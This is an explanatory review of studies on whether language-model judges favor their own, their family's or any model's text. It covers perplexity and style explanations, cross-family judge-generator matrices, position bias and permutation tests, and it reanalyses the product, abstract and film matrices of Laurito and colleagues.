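# Do language models prefer their own text or any language model's text? Evidence from comparisons across model families

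## What are the possible preferences, and what does each explanation predict?

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama or Qwen, is trained to predict and produce text. People also use LLMs to choose between texts, for example to recommend a product, shortlist papers or grade other models' answers. LLMs now write much of the text being compared. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model favors machine-written text more than the text's quality justifies, and whether it favors all such text or mainly its own.

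In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 109 products from an e-commerce site and had GPT-4 reduce each seller's description to a list of features. A language model then wrote a new description from the product's title and that list. They showed a model the seller's description and the model-written one, and asked it to recommend one product from a marketplace. Both descriptions were of the same product, so only the writing differed. They asked twice, with the order swapped, because many models have a position bias, meaning they tend to choose the text shown first, or the one shown last, whatever it says. The models picked the model-written description more often than human readers did.

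The judge, called the selector or evaluator in some papers, is the model that chooses between texts. It may pick one of two texts, rank several, or score each one. The generator is the model that wrote a text. A model family is one developer's line of models, which usually share training data and methods, and a sibling is another model in the judge's family. If the judge is GPT-4, for example, GPT-3.5 is a sibling but Claude is not.

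Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter, uses the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which "blue" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. The sentence ending in "blue" therefore has lower perplexity than the one ending in "refrigerator". Perplexity is the Nth root of the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole text, where N is the number of words. Taking the root keeps long texts from counting as surprising merely because they are long.

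The same text has different perplexities for different models. On the text "red red red red blue", a model that gives each of three colors a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two colors 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89. Perplexity could therefore explain favoritism, since different texts could have low perplexity for each judge. Jurafsky and Martin add that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models use identical vocabularies. A researcher can safely rank texts by their perplexity for one judge, but usually cannot compare perplexities between judges.

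### Four reasons for the same choice

If GPT-4 is the judge in the product test and recommends the description that GPT-4 wrote, the description may simply be better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, concede that a model's preference for its own text "can be justifiable" in that case. The usual check is to compare the model's choices with those of human readers. Laurito and colleagues had research assistants choose between the same descriptions without knowing who wrote them, and treated the assistants' choices as an upper limit on how much real quality could explain. This check is rough because they had 13 assistants, and because people may also be susceptible to fluent machine prose, an effect that Laurito and colleagues call "AI charisma". If people share the bias, their agreement with the judge is weak evidence of quality.

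A GPT-4 judge may instead favor the text because GPT-4 wrote it. Own-model preference is how much more a judge favors its own model's text than other judges favor the same text.

The model may favor the text because a GPT model wrote it, in which case a description by GPT-3.5 would get a similar boost. This is called family preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Play Favorites* that models with the same architecture or training data might also evaluate text in similar ways, which would explain this preference.

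Lastly, the judge may favor the text because a language model wrote it, in which case it would have picked a description by Claude or Llama just as readily. This is a general preference for model text, which means favoring any model's text over human text more than human readers do.

Nothing forces a choice among the four. Spiliopoulou and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum, which in simplified form is

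judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a sibling wrote it).

The human score is a proxy for quality, β measures how closely the judge follows that score, γ measures own-model bias, and λ measures family bias. In the worked example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, the baseline is zero, and two texts both have a human score of 0.5. The judge gives its own text 0.65 and the other model's text 0.4.

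Their data contain no human-written answers, so the sum has no term for general preference. If we add one that gives any model's text a bonus of 0.05, and set λ to 0.1 (both numbers are invented for illustration), then at equal quality the judge gives a human text 0.40, an unrelated model's text 0.45, a sibling's text 0.55 and its own 0.70. A study that compared only the human text with the judge's own would find a gap of 0.30 and might well report it as self-preference. But any model's text would get 0.05 of that gap, and a sibling's text would get a further 0.10. Only the remaining 0.15 is specific to the judge's own text.

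### Where the question came from

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that LLM judges favor their own answers. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed. They also noted that a controlled experiment is hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

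In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues asked whether a model prefers a text because it wrote it. They distinguished self-preference, which is favoring one's own output, from self-recognition, which is being able to tell one's own output from that of others. A model can favor its own output without recognizing it. They reported that self-preference and self-recognition rise together, and argued that recognition causes the preference.

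The rival explanation is that judges favor text they find probable. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, from early 2024, gave the name "likelihood bias" to judges' tendency to overrate probable sentences and underrate improbable ones, compared with human scores. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) applied the idea to self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, whose first version appeared in 2024. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so a judge that favors probable text will favor its own even without recognizing it. They found that most of their judges favored low-perplexity (high-probability) text regardless of who had written it.

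Laurito and colleagues then made human writing the main comparison, which revealed a general preference for text written by language models. In the same year, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges also favor models similar to themselves. It compared judges' scores with a measure of how similarly judge and generator behave, corrected for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. The two correlated strongly (r = 0.84 on average), and the relationship held after controlling for accuracy. On this evidence, judges may favor models from their own family mostly because those models behave like them.

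The newest results disagree on whether models usually prefer their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, each of eight recent judges favored its own model's answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured 20 models and found that 8 favored their own text, 9 were biased against it, and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own text.

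### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in who should benefit. In the table, "extra" means favor beyond what the quality of the text would earn.

| Explanation | Judge's own text | Siblings' text | Other families' text | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict self-recognition | Extra favor | None | None | Do not share the favor |
| Shared style | Extra favor | The same | The same | Share it less, or not at all |
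| Perplexity | Most extra favor | Less | Less again, but more than human text | Share it less |
| Better quality | No extra | No extra | No extra | Agree with the judges |

The strict self-recognition explanation requires judges that can recognize their own writing. That was doubtful for the models of 2023 and is much less so now. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked which model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

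These mistakes complicate the first row of the table. A judge that recognizes its developer's style but cannot tell one version from the next would also favor sibling models, and a Claude judge would favor Kimi K3 by mistake. Favoritism toward siblings therefore refutes only the strict form of the recognition explanation. Desai and colleagues tested whether models can name an author when asked, which does not show that authorship affects their verdicts when nobody has asked.

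To explain a preference for the style that models share, Laurito and colleagues propose a halo effect, in which reading model prose improves a judge's opinion of whatever the prose describes. They do not assume that the judge knows a model wrote it. They also leave open the possibility that judges react to something model prose lacks. Human text carries traces of the writer's class, ethnicity or nationality, and a judge with ordinary social prejudices might mark it down for them. Under either mechanism, judges would favor all model text about equally.

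If a judge prefers any language model's text, how equally it favors different models should depend on what their texts have in common. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 current models on 25 measures. On its scale, 1 means that two different models answer a prompt as similarly as one model answers it twice, and 0 means that the answers are no closer than random pairs. Overall meaning scored 0.905, while overlap in wording, by one common measure, scored 0.341. The ways responses open and close scored 0.115 and 0.101. A judge that chooses by content would therefore treat all the models nearly alike, while a judge that chooses by openings and formatting would find many differences between them.

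The perplexity explanation predicts that a judge will prefer its own text most, then text from other models in its family, then text from other families, then human text. The size of each step depends on how alike the writers are. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for the step between a judge's family and other families. It measured how well judges from four families predicted each other's answers, and never let a judge see its own output. The mean log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was −0.69 for text from the judge's family and −1.38 for text from other families. Judges therefore gave a typical token a probability of about one half within their family and one quarter outside it, for perplexities of about 2 and 4. Linguistic evidence is consistent with this. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models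 of one family tend to cluster together in grammar and vocabulary, with the Gemma family well apart from all the others.

Qiu and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more similar to one another, while different models' answers became less similar. Among the measures that changed significantly, the distance between a single model's answers shrank on 17 of 22, and the distance between models grew on 14 of 21. If perplexity drives the choices, newer judges should show a larger drop in preference from their own text to everyone else's than older judges did. The shared-style explanation doesn't predict this change.

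The evidence for the last step, from other models' text to human text, is more circumstantial. Panickssery and colleagues mention that many programs that detect machine writing rely on perplexity, which suggests that machine text is usually less surprising than human text. The whole ordering is only a tendency, because a weak model's short, bland sentences could easily be less surprising to a strong judge than the judge's own more elaborate prose.

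Recognition and perplexity are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Panickssery and colleagues point out that if a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is how the recognition works, not a competing cause. The same could be true of low perplexity, since a judge might identify its own writing by how predictable it is. Texts that a judge finds predictable but did not write help distinguish the two explanations, because perplexity predicts that the judge will favor them and strict self-recognition does not.

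If judges prefer certain texts because they are better, every judge should prefer the same texts, and so should people. Some disagreement will appear even if only quality matters, because human readers disagree with each other and judges differ in skill. But quality alone cannot explain a judge that regularly rates its own model's text higher than equally competent judges do.

If judges favor only text from their own model or family, a seller who tunes a description to one model gains little with the others, and a panel of models from different families can reduce the bias, as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found when it paired GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If judges favor model text in general, the same description works on all of them, and a panel of language models will be biased no matter how many developers its models come from.

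## How does a matrix of generators and judges separate the possible preferences?

When a judge picks its own model's text, the choice fits all four explanations, and repeating the question does not distinguish them. Seeing how other judges treat the same text, and how the same judge treats other models' texts, does help distinguish them. Researchers collect both in a cross-family matrix, a table with one row for each judge and one column for each generator, covering models from several families. Each cell holds the share of trials in which that judge chose that generator's text. If the same models serve as judges and generators, the diagonal cells show how often each model chose its own text.

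Long before language models, psychologists had similar tables, in which everyone in a group rates how much they like everyone else. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2020) describes the usual way to split such ratings into parts. Ann's rating of Ben is the sum of the group's average rating, how much Ann likes people in general, how much people in general like Ben, and a remainder, which is Ann's particular liking for Ben.

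Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied the same idea to the matrices of Laurito and colleagues, and added a term for the diagonal:

y = μ + generator effect + judge effect + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + noise

Here y is the share in one cell and μ is the table's average. The generator effect is how much more or less often than average the judges as a group choose that generator's text. The judge effect is how strongly that judge favors the generators' texts in general. γ is the own-model premium. The noise includes sampling error and any effect specific to one pair, such as one judge choosing Mixtral's text unusually often for no known reason.

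For example, suppose that μ is 0.70, that judges choose GPT-4's text 0.10 more often than average, and that GPT-4 as a judge chooses model text 0.05 less often than average. The predicted share for the cell where GPT-4 judges itself is then 0.75. If the observed share is 0.80, GPT-4 chooses its own text 0.05 more often than predicted. This excess could be specific to that cell, so it counts as evidence of own-model preference only if the other diagonal cells also tend to be higher than predicted.

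In a complete square table, every row and every column contains one diagonal cell, so the generator and judge effects cancel. The best estimate of γ is the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of all the other cells.

### What the text competes against

When the alternative is always a human text, as in the tests of Laurito and colleagues, μ can take any value from 0 to 1, and a general preference for model text raises it. μ also rises if the model text is better written, so the table needs a row for human readers too. If models pick the model text 79% of the time and people pick it 60%, the general preference is 19 percentage points. Any own-model premium appears on the diagonal of the same table.

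Many other studies compare models' texts only with each other. Every comparison then has a machine-written winner and a machine-written loser, so each judge's row averages exactly 0.5 whatever the judge prefers. A judge that would choose any machine text over any human text has the same average as a judge with no such preference. Because the design fixes μ at 0.5 and every judge effect at zero, it can't show a general preference for machine text. It can still show own-model and family preferences, because those are preferences for some machine texts over others. Rankings have the same limitation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, each judge ranked the same eight machine-written answers, so every judge's ranks averaged 4.5.

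### How siblings distort the premium

This example has two model families, A and B, with two models each. All four models write and judge, and each comparison is between a model's text and a human's. The shares below are invented.

| Judge | A1's text | A2's text | B1's text | B2's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
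| B2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Every judge gives its own text 0.85, its sibling's text 0.80 and the other family's texts 0.75. The diagonal averages 0.85, and the other twelve cells average 0.767 because each row has one sibling cell and two cross-family cells. The premium is the difference, 0.083, although a judge favors its own text over its sibling's by only 0.05. The remaining 0.033 comes from family preference, because eight of the twelve off-diagonal cells are scores for the other family's texts, which lack the family bonus.

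Adding the family term λ from the sum of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, as Żatuchin does, fixes this problem. The fit then gives λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10. As in that sum, γ is the full advantage of a judge's own text over other families' text, so its advantage over a sibling's text is γ − λ, or 0.05.

With only one model per family, the matrix can't separate family preference from self-preference. There are no sibling cells from which to estimate λ, so the premium includes the whole family preference.

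A published matrix contains a leak of this kind. In 2024, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 answer questions from two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and measured how strongly each model favored the written passage. Żatuchin computed a premium, γ, of 0.148 from their table. Adding a family term, λ, raised γ to 0.203 and gave a λ of 0.163, so a model's own passages had an advantage of only about 0.04 over its sibling's. This advantage is hard to interpret because a passage that a model wrote from memory usually agrees with the answer the model would give without it.

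The same arithmetic applies to *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which used four families of two models each. It found the advantage of 1.22 places for a judge's own answers, and also that judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other families' judges did. As the paper warns, this family average cannot isolate family preference, because in half of the judgments a judge is ranking its own answer. But if both averages weight all judges and answers equally, they imply that a judge raised its own answer by about 1.4 places, and that of the other model in its family by about 1.2, compared with judges from other families. This estimate comes without a margin of error, but it implies that most of what looks like self-preference is family preference.

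### Strong candidates look like favorites

Differences in quality don't distort averages over a whole table much, but they can distort a separate figure for each judge, since the obvious method is to compare the judge's own cell with the rest of its row. If Qwen writes better answers than its rivals, a fair Qwen judge will rate Qwen's answers higher. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a judge with a fixed bonus for its own answers and changing only how good those answers were. When the answers were weak, the bonus offset their lower quality, and the judge's average scores for itself and for others were similar. When the answers were strong, the gap between those averages was much larger than the bonus.

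Awuni and colleagues worked out the size of the error for four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Models never judged their own output, so a diagonal cell holds a judge's support for the other model in its family. All the candidates were machine-written, and each comparison split one point of support between two of them. The share that judge family j gives candidate family c is then

share = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j,c)

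where b(c) is the candidate's general strength and γ(j,c) is the extra support that this judge gives this candidate. The strengths add up to zero over the four families. If Qwen's strength is b, the other three therefore average −b/3, and the gap between them is b + b/3, or 4b/3. The extra support also adds up to zero along each row and down each column. Comparing the diagonal cell with the rest of its row therefore gives

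row difference = 4/3 × (b + γ)

If we hold the candidate fixed and compare judges instead, b is the same in every cell and drops out:

column difference = 4/3 × γ

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a share of 0.620. Each row adds up to 2, so it gave the other families an average of 0.460, and the row difference is 0.160. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average, so the column difference is only 0.076. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and other families' answers an average of 0.501, for a row difference of −0.004. The other judges gave Yi's answers an average of 0.421, so the column difference is again 0.076. Relative to the other judges, Qwen and Yi favored their own families by the same amount, although the row differences suggest that only Qwen did.

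Awuni and colleagues also estimated each family's ability from its wins and losses. The row differences correlated strongly with ability (r = 0.95), but the column differences did not (r = −0.24). Using rows or columns changes the results for individual families, but the average over all four is 0.067 either way because the differences in ability cancel.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports one row measure and two column measures for the same judgments. The row measure, win rate, is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The column measures compare a judge's rating of its own answer with the other judges' ratings of that answer. Score bias uses scores from 0 to 5, and rank bias uses ranks, measured in places gained.

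| Judge | Win rate | Score bias | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 |

The Qwen judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges did, but their win rates make them look unbiased or even modest because their answers were the weakest of the eight. GPT-5.6 Terra also ranked its own answer more than two places higher than the other judges did, so its score bias probably reflects harsh scoring of all answers rather than harshness toward itself. Scores depend on how generous a judge is, and comparing scores within a column doesn't remove this effect because the scores come from different judges. Ranks do remove it, since every judge has the same eight places to assign.

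However, the other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. Its rank bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum, so having a lower rank bias than Terra does not make it a fairer judge.

A column comparison also depends on the other judges. If they all marked down GPT's text unfairly, a GPT judge that scored it correctly would look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoid this by using human scores as the standard, but they must assume that people and judges otherwise share the same biases. If judges like long answers more than people do, and a judge's own answers are short, the method could miss its self-preference. When the researchers replaced the human scores with the average of judges from other families, their results barely changed.

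A judge's mistakes can also look like self-preference. A judge that gets a question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compared a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's answers, where self-preference is impossible. Under this comparison, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

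### Could the diagonal be high by chance?

Even if no model favored itself, noise would push some diagonal cells above their predicted values. Żatuchin tested for this with an exact permutation test. If authorship makes no difference, it should not matter which judge counts as "self" for each generator. The test therefore reassigns those labels in every possible way, so that Claude might count as "self" for GPT-4's text, and calculates the premium each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, with a premium at least as large as the observed premium. Each assignment uses one cell from every row and column, so differences in generator strength and judge leniency cancel out. The test does not assume that the noise follows a bell curve.

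Five models allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or 0.008. Four models allow 24 assignments, for a minimum of 0.042. Three models allow only six, so a three-model table cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however strongly each model favors itself.

In the invented table above, the true assignment gives a premium of 0.083. If each judge is paired with its sibling's text instead of its own, the premium falls to 0.017. None of the other 23 assignments gives a premium as large as the true one, so p = 1/24.

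Suppose that the judges in that table had no own-model preference and gave their own and their sibling's text 0.80 alike. Four of the 24 assignments would tie for the highest premium, so p would be 0.17, which is correctly nonsignificant. In a table with four families of two, however, 16 of the 40,320 assignments would tie, and family preference alone would produce a p of 0.0004. One solution is to swap labels only between siblings. Four pairs allow 16 such arrangements, for a minimum p of 0.06, so a study would need at least five pairs to get below 0.05.

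### Adding models or adding trials

Each cell in these studies contains hundreds of trials, but the trials are not all separate pieces of evidence. When Żatuchin treated them as separate in the matrices of Laurito and colleagues, the pooled premium looked highly significant (z = 3.9), whereas the permutation test gave p = 0.14.

Enough trials can establish that GPT-4 chooses its own text 5 points more often than the averages predict. That alone doesn't show self-preference, because GPT-4 may also choose Mixtral's text 5 points more often than predicted. Evidence that models favor themselves requires the diagonal cells to stand out from the other cells, which also deviate from the predictions. These deviations were large on products, where the cells varied 3.7 times as much as random sampling of trials would produce, and on film summaries, where they varied 7.4 times as much. On paper abstracts,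 the figure was only 1.1.

Some of this variation comes from unstable judges. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs and gave them shares of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70. The number of trials without a valid choice rose from 22 to 94 to 142 over the same runs.

The standard error of the premium, a measure of its uncertainty, has two parts:

standard error = √((interaction variance + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1))

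The interaction variance measures variation specific to individual cells, p is the typical share, n is the number of trials per cell, and k is the number of models. Adding models reduces the whole expression, while adding trials reduces only p(1 − p)/n.

Żatuchin's planning example uses a typical share of 0.7 and quirks with a standard deviation of 0.037. With five models and 200 trials per cell, the standard error is 0.025. Unlimited trials would lower it only to 0.0185, while ten models with 200 trials per cell would lower it to 0.016.

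Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. For a premium of 0.05, a study of five models with 200 trials per cell has 66% power. Raising the trials to 3,000 per cell increases power to 85% but requires 75,000 trials in total. A study of eight models with 200 trials per cell reaches 86% with only 12,800. These figures could be off by about 10 percentage points, because Żatuchin had to estimate the size of the quirks from small tables.

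The formula counts each added model as independent evidence, which is optimistic. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. The judges came from eight developers, one of which supplied seven, and models from the same developer often share weaknesses. Treating the judges as independent made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times too small. After correction, only two of the four effects were still clearly larger than the study's minimum meaningful size.

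Judges from different families are not fully independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In 28% of the panels it tested, the result was significant when every vote was counted as independent but not when each pair of texts was counted once.

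Errors that all judges share distort the estimate of the own-model premium less than the estimate of the general preference. If every judge overrates Claude's writing, scores rise across the whole Claude column and the premium does not change. But an error that makes every judge overrate machine text is the general preference itself, and detecting it requires human readers or some other outside standard.

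### Position bias pulls cells toward one half

A judge that always chooses the text shown first can invalidate a study that shows each pair in only one order. An early version of JudgeSense always put the correct answer first, so a judge that answered "A" every time got a perfect score. If a study shows each pair in both orders, the same judge scores exactly 0.5.

But showing both orders does not recover what the judge would have chosen without its habit of taking the first text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that takes the first text 80% of the time and otherwise chooses model text 90% of the time. Over both orders, it chooses model text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time. If it otherwise chose another generator's text 80% of the time, the result would be 56%, so a 10-point difference in preference shrinks to 2 points.

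Position bias distorts the results most when it is stronger on the diagonal, where models judge their own text, than elsewhere. In the product test, position decided 72% of the items when Llama 3.1 70B judged its own descriptions, against 26% in the comparison cells. As a result, Llama's share for its own text was 0.195 below the comparison cells, which looked like a bias against its own writing. When only items where the judge picked the same text in both orders were counted, Llama's share was 0.019 above the comparison cells. Mixtral's results were distorted in the opposite direction, and its apparent favoritism fell from 0.121 to 0.002. Żatuchin could check only four such rows, and on average position decided about as many items on the diagonal as off it (42% against 41%).

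A researcher can detect position bias by counting reversals, the pairs for which a judge picks a different winner when the order changes. Random inconsistency also produces reversals. If a judge picks the text it prefers with probability p each time, whatever the order, the probability that it picks each text once is 2p(1 − p). This is at most 50%, when p is 0.5, so random inconsistency alone cannot explain a higher reversal rate.

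Suppose instead that a judge ignores the texts and picks whichever comes first with probability q. It reverses when it picks the first text both times or the second text both times, so the probability of a reversal is q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. Awuni and colleagues' Gemma judge reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to choosing the first text about 88% of the time. A rate below 50% does not identify the cause of the reversals. Llama reversed on 47.3% of pairs, which either mild position bias or inconsistency could explain.

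Awuni and colleagues count every reversed pair as a tie, which removes the position bias along with any real preference the judge had. When they kept only the pairs without reversals, the family preference rose from 0.067 to 0.211. They do not treat the larger figure as a correction, because the remaining pairs may be unusual and come disproportionately from the steadier judges, especially Qwen. The true preference could be higher than 0.067, but these data are not enough to determine its size. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of the chosen text in every trial, so that analysts can model the bias instead of discarding the affected items.

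### Comparing premiums between studies

The same strength of preference adds fewer percentage points when a judge already chooses a text most of the time. A share of 95% can rise by at most 5 points, compared with 50 points for a share of 50%. Statisticians therefore often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share. Log-odds have no upper limit.

Adding 0.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.35. If the base share is 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.35 and the share rises to 57.4%, a gain of about 7 points. If the base share is 78%, the odds rise from 3.55 to 4.79 and the share rises to 82.7%, a gain of about 5 points. At 95%, the gain is only about 1 point.

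A preference of the same strength produces different gaps in percentage points depending on the base rate. When machine texts compete with each other, the rates at which judges choose them center on 50%. In the product test of Laurito and colleagues, where machine texts competed with human texts, judges chose the machine text about 78% of the time on average. A 5-point advantage there is as strong as a 7-point advantage in an all-machine comparison. Awuni and colleagues estimated a family effect of 0.27 to 0.30 in log-odds, depending on what else they controlled for. That is about 7 points at their base rate but would have been 4 to 5 points in the product test.

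Log-odds do not remove position bias. For the judge that usually takes the first text, the real shares of 90% and 80% differ by 0.81 in log-odds, while the observed shares of 58% and 56% differ by only 0.08. Two studies whose judges have equally strong preferences can therefore report very different premiums on either scale if the judges in one pay more attention to the order of the texts.

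## Given a choice between human and model text, do judges single out their own model's?

The best evidence so far suggests that judges hardly single out their own model's text. Laurito and colleagues included a human text in every comparison and used the same five models as generators and judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. On most tasks, the judges chose machine text more often than people did, but they chose their own model's text barely more often than other models' text. It is harder to tell whether their shared preference for machine text is a bias, because that depends on how good the human comparison is.

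### What the judges chose and what people chose

Besides the 109 products, the study covered 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each paper, a model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract. The judge saw both abstracts and recommended one of the two papers for a literature review. For each film, the model got only the title and year, so it wrote the plot summary from what it had learned in training. The judge compared that summary with one from Wikipedia and recommended a film to buy.

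The research assistants, six for each task, chose between the human texts and the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues collected no human choices for the other three generators. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine text, averaged over the five judges or over the assistants.

| Task | GPT-4's text: judges | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: judges | GPT-3.5's text: people |
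|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People usually preferred the seller's product descriptions, while the judges preferred the model's. For abstracts and film summaries, both people and judges tended to prefer GPT-4's text, the judges more strongly. People and judges chose GPT-3.5's film summaries equally often.

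Which model wrote the text also affected the judges' choices more than people's. The judges chose GPT-4's text more often than GPT-3.5's by 23 percentage points on products, 18 on abstracts and 14 on films. The differences among people were 7, 12 and 1. A general preference for machine text would not by itself explain this pattern, since both models' texts are machine-written. The judges seem to favor some feature that GPT-4's writing has more of, and to favor it more than people do.

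### What remains for the judge's own model

Laurito and colleagues did not test whether judges gave extra favor to their own model's text. In October 2026, Żatuchin tested this by rebuilding the three matrices from the counts in their public code repository. The 75 cells contain 21,828 valid trials, and all of them match the published values. The table gives the own-model premium for each task, with p-values from the permutation test described earlier.

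| Task | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | 95% interval | p | Power to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.24 | 82% |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.74 | 88% |
| Film summaries | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.07 | 42% |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.14 | 97% |

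For product descriptions, judges picked their own model's text over the seller's 78.8% of the time and another model's text over the seller's 77.5% of the time. Żatuchin also checked which judge liked each generator's text most. If judges favored their own text, that judge would often be the generator's own model. It was in only 4 of 15 cases, close to the 3 expected by chance with five judges per generator.

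The other effects in the same matrices are much larger than the own-model premium, for which Żatuchin's pooled upper bound is about 4 points. Every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, 41 to 59 points above the rate for human raters. Within a matrix, the most and least popular generators differed by 18 to 26 points. A seller trying to get a product chosen by one of these judges would have gained far more by having GPT-4 write the description than by using the judge's own model.

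There was also no sign of family preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same developer, chose each other's text slightly less often than the averages predict, by 0.012 on products, 0.016 on abstracts and 0.039 on films. With only two such cells in each matrix, this test could hardly have detected a family preference, and it can't separate a family effect from a difference in strength between the two models.

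The null result does not rule out a small premium. With the three tasks pooled, the smallest premium the design would detect 80% of the time is 3.4 points, so it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The film result is the least conclusive of the three because its interval reaches 12 points.

The premium is also an average over five judges. If one judge favored its own text by 15 points and the other four were neutral, the average premium would be 3 points, which this study would probably miss. Some models may also favor their own text while others mark it down, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* found among its 20 judges, and these effects would offset each other in the average. The matrices are therefore evidence against a sizeable own-model preference common to all five models, but not against one in a particular model.

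How the texts were produced may also have affected the premiums. For products, all five generators worked from the same feature lists, which GPT-4 had written. That could have made their descriptions more alike, leaving fewer differences for an own-model preference to act on. For films, each generator relied on its own memory of the plot. A judge that remembers the film the same way may find its own summary more accurate, which could raise the premium even without a preference for the writing itself. Żatuchin makes the same objection to the question-answering matrix of Tan and colleagues but considers the matrices of Laurito and colleagues free of the problem because both texts describe an item from the same facts. This fairly describes the products and papers but not the films, which had the largest premium.

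Żatuchin declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so it matters to his business whether models share the same preferences or each prefer their own text. The counts are public, so anyone can recompute the figures. A more serious limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current models are much better at telling which developer's model wrote a text. If recognition causes own-model preference, these judges may have been too poor at recognition to show it.

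### Is the shared taste a bias?

Laurito and colleagues define the bias as how much more often models choose machine text than people do. *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal, questions on three grounds whether this difference shows bias. The judges were not told who had written each text, so they may have reacted to style rather than authorship. The human texts, especially those by amateurs, may have been less polished than the machine texts, so Yu asked for a comparison with expert writers. And if developers train models to communicate effectively, a model's preference for such writing may reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

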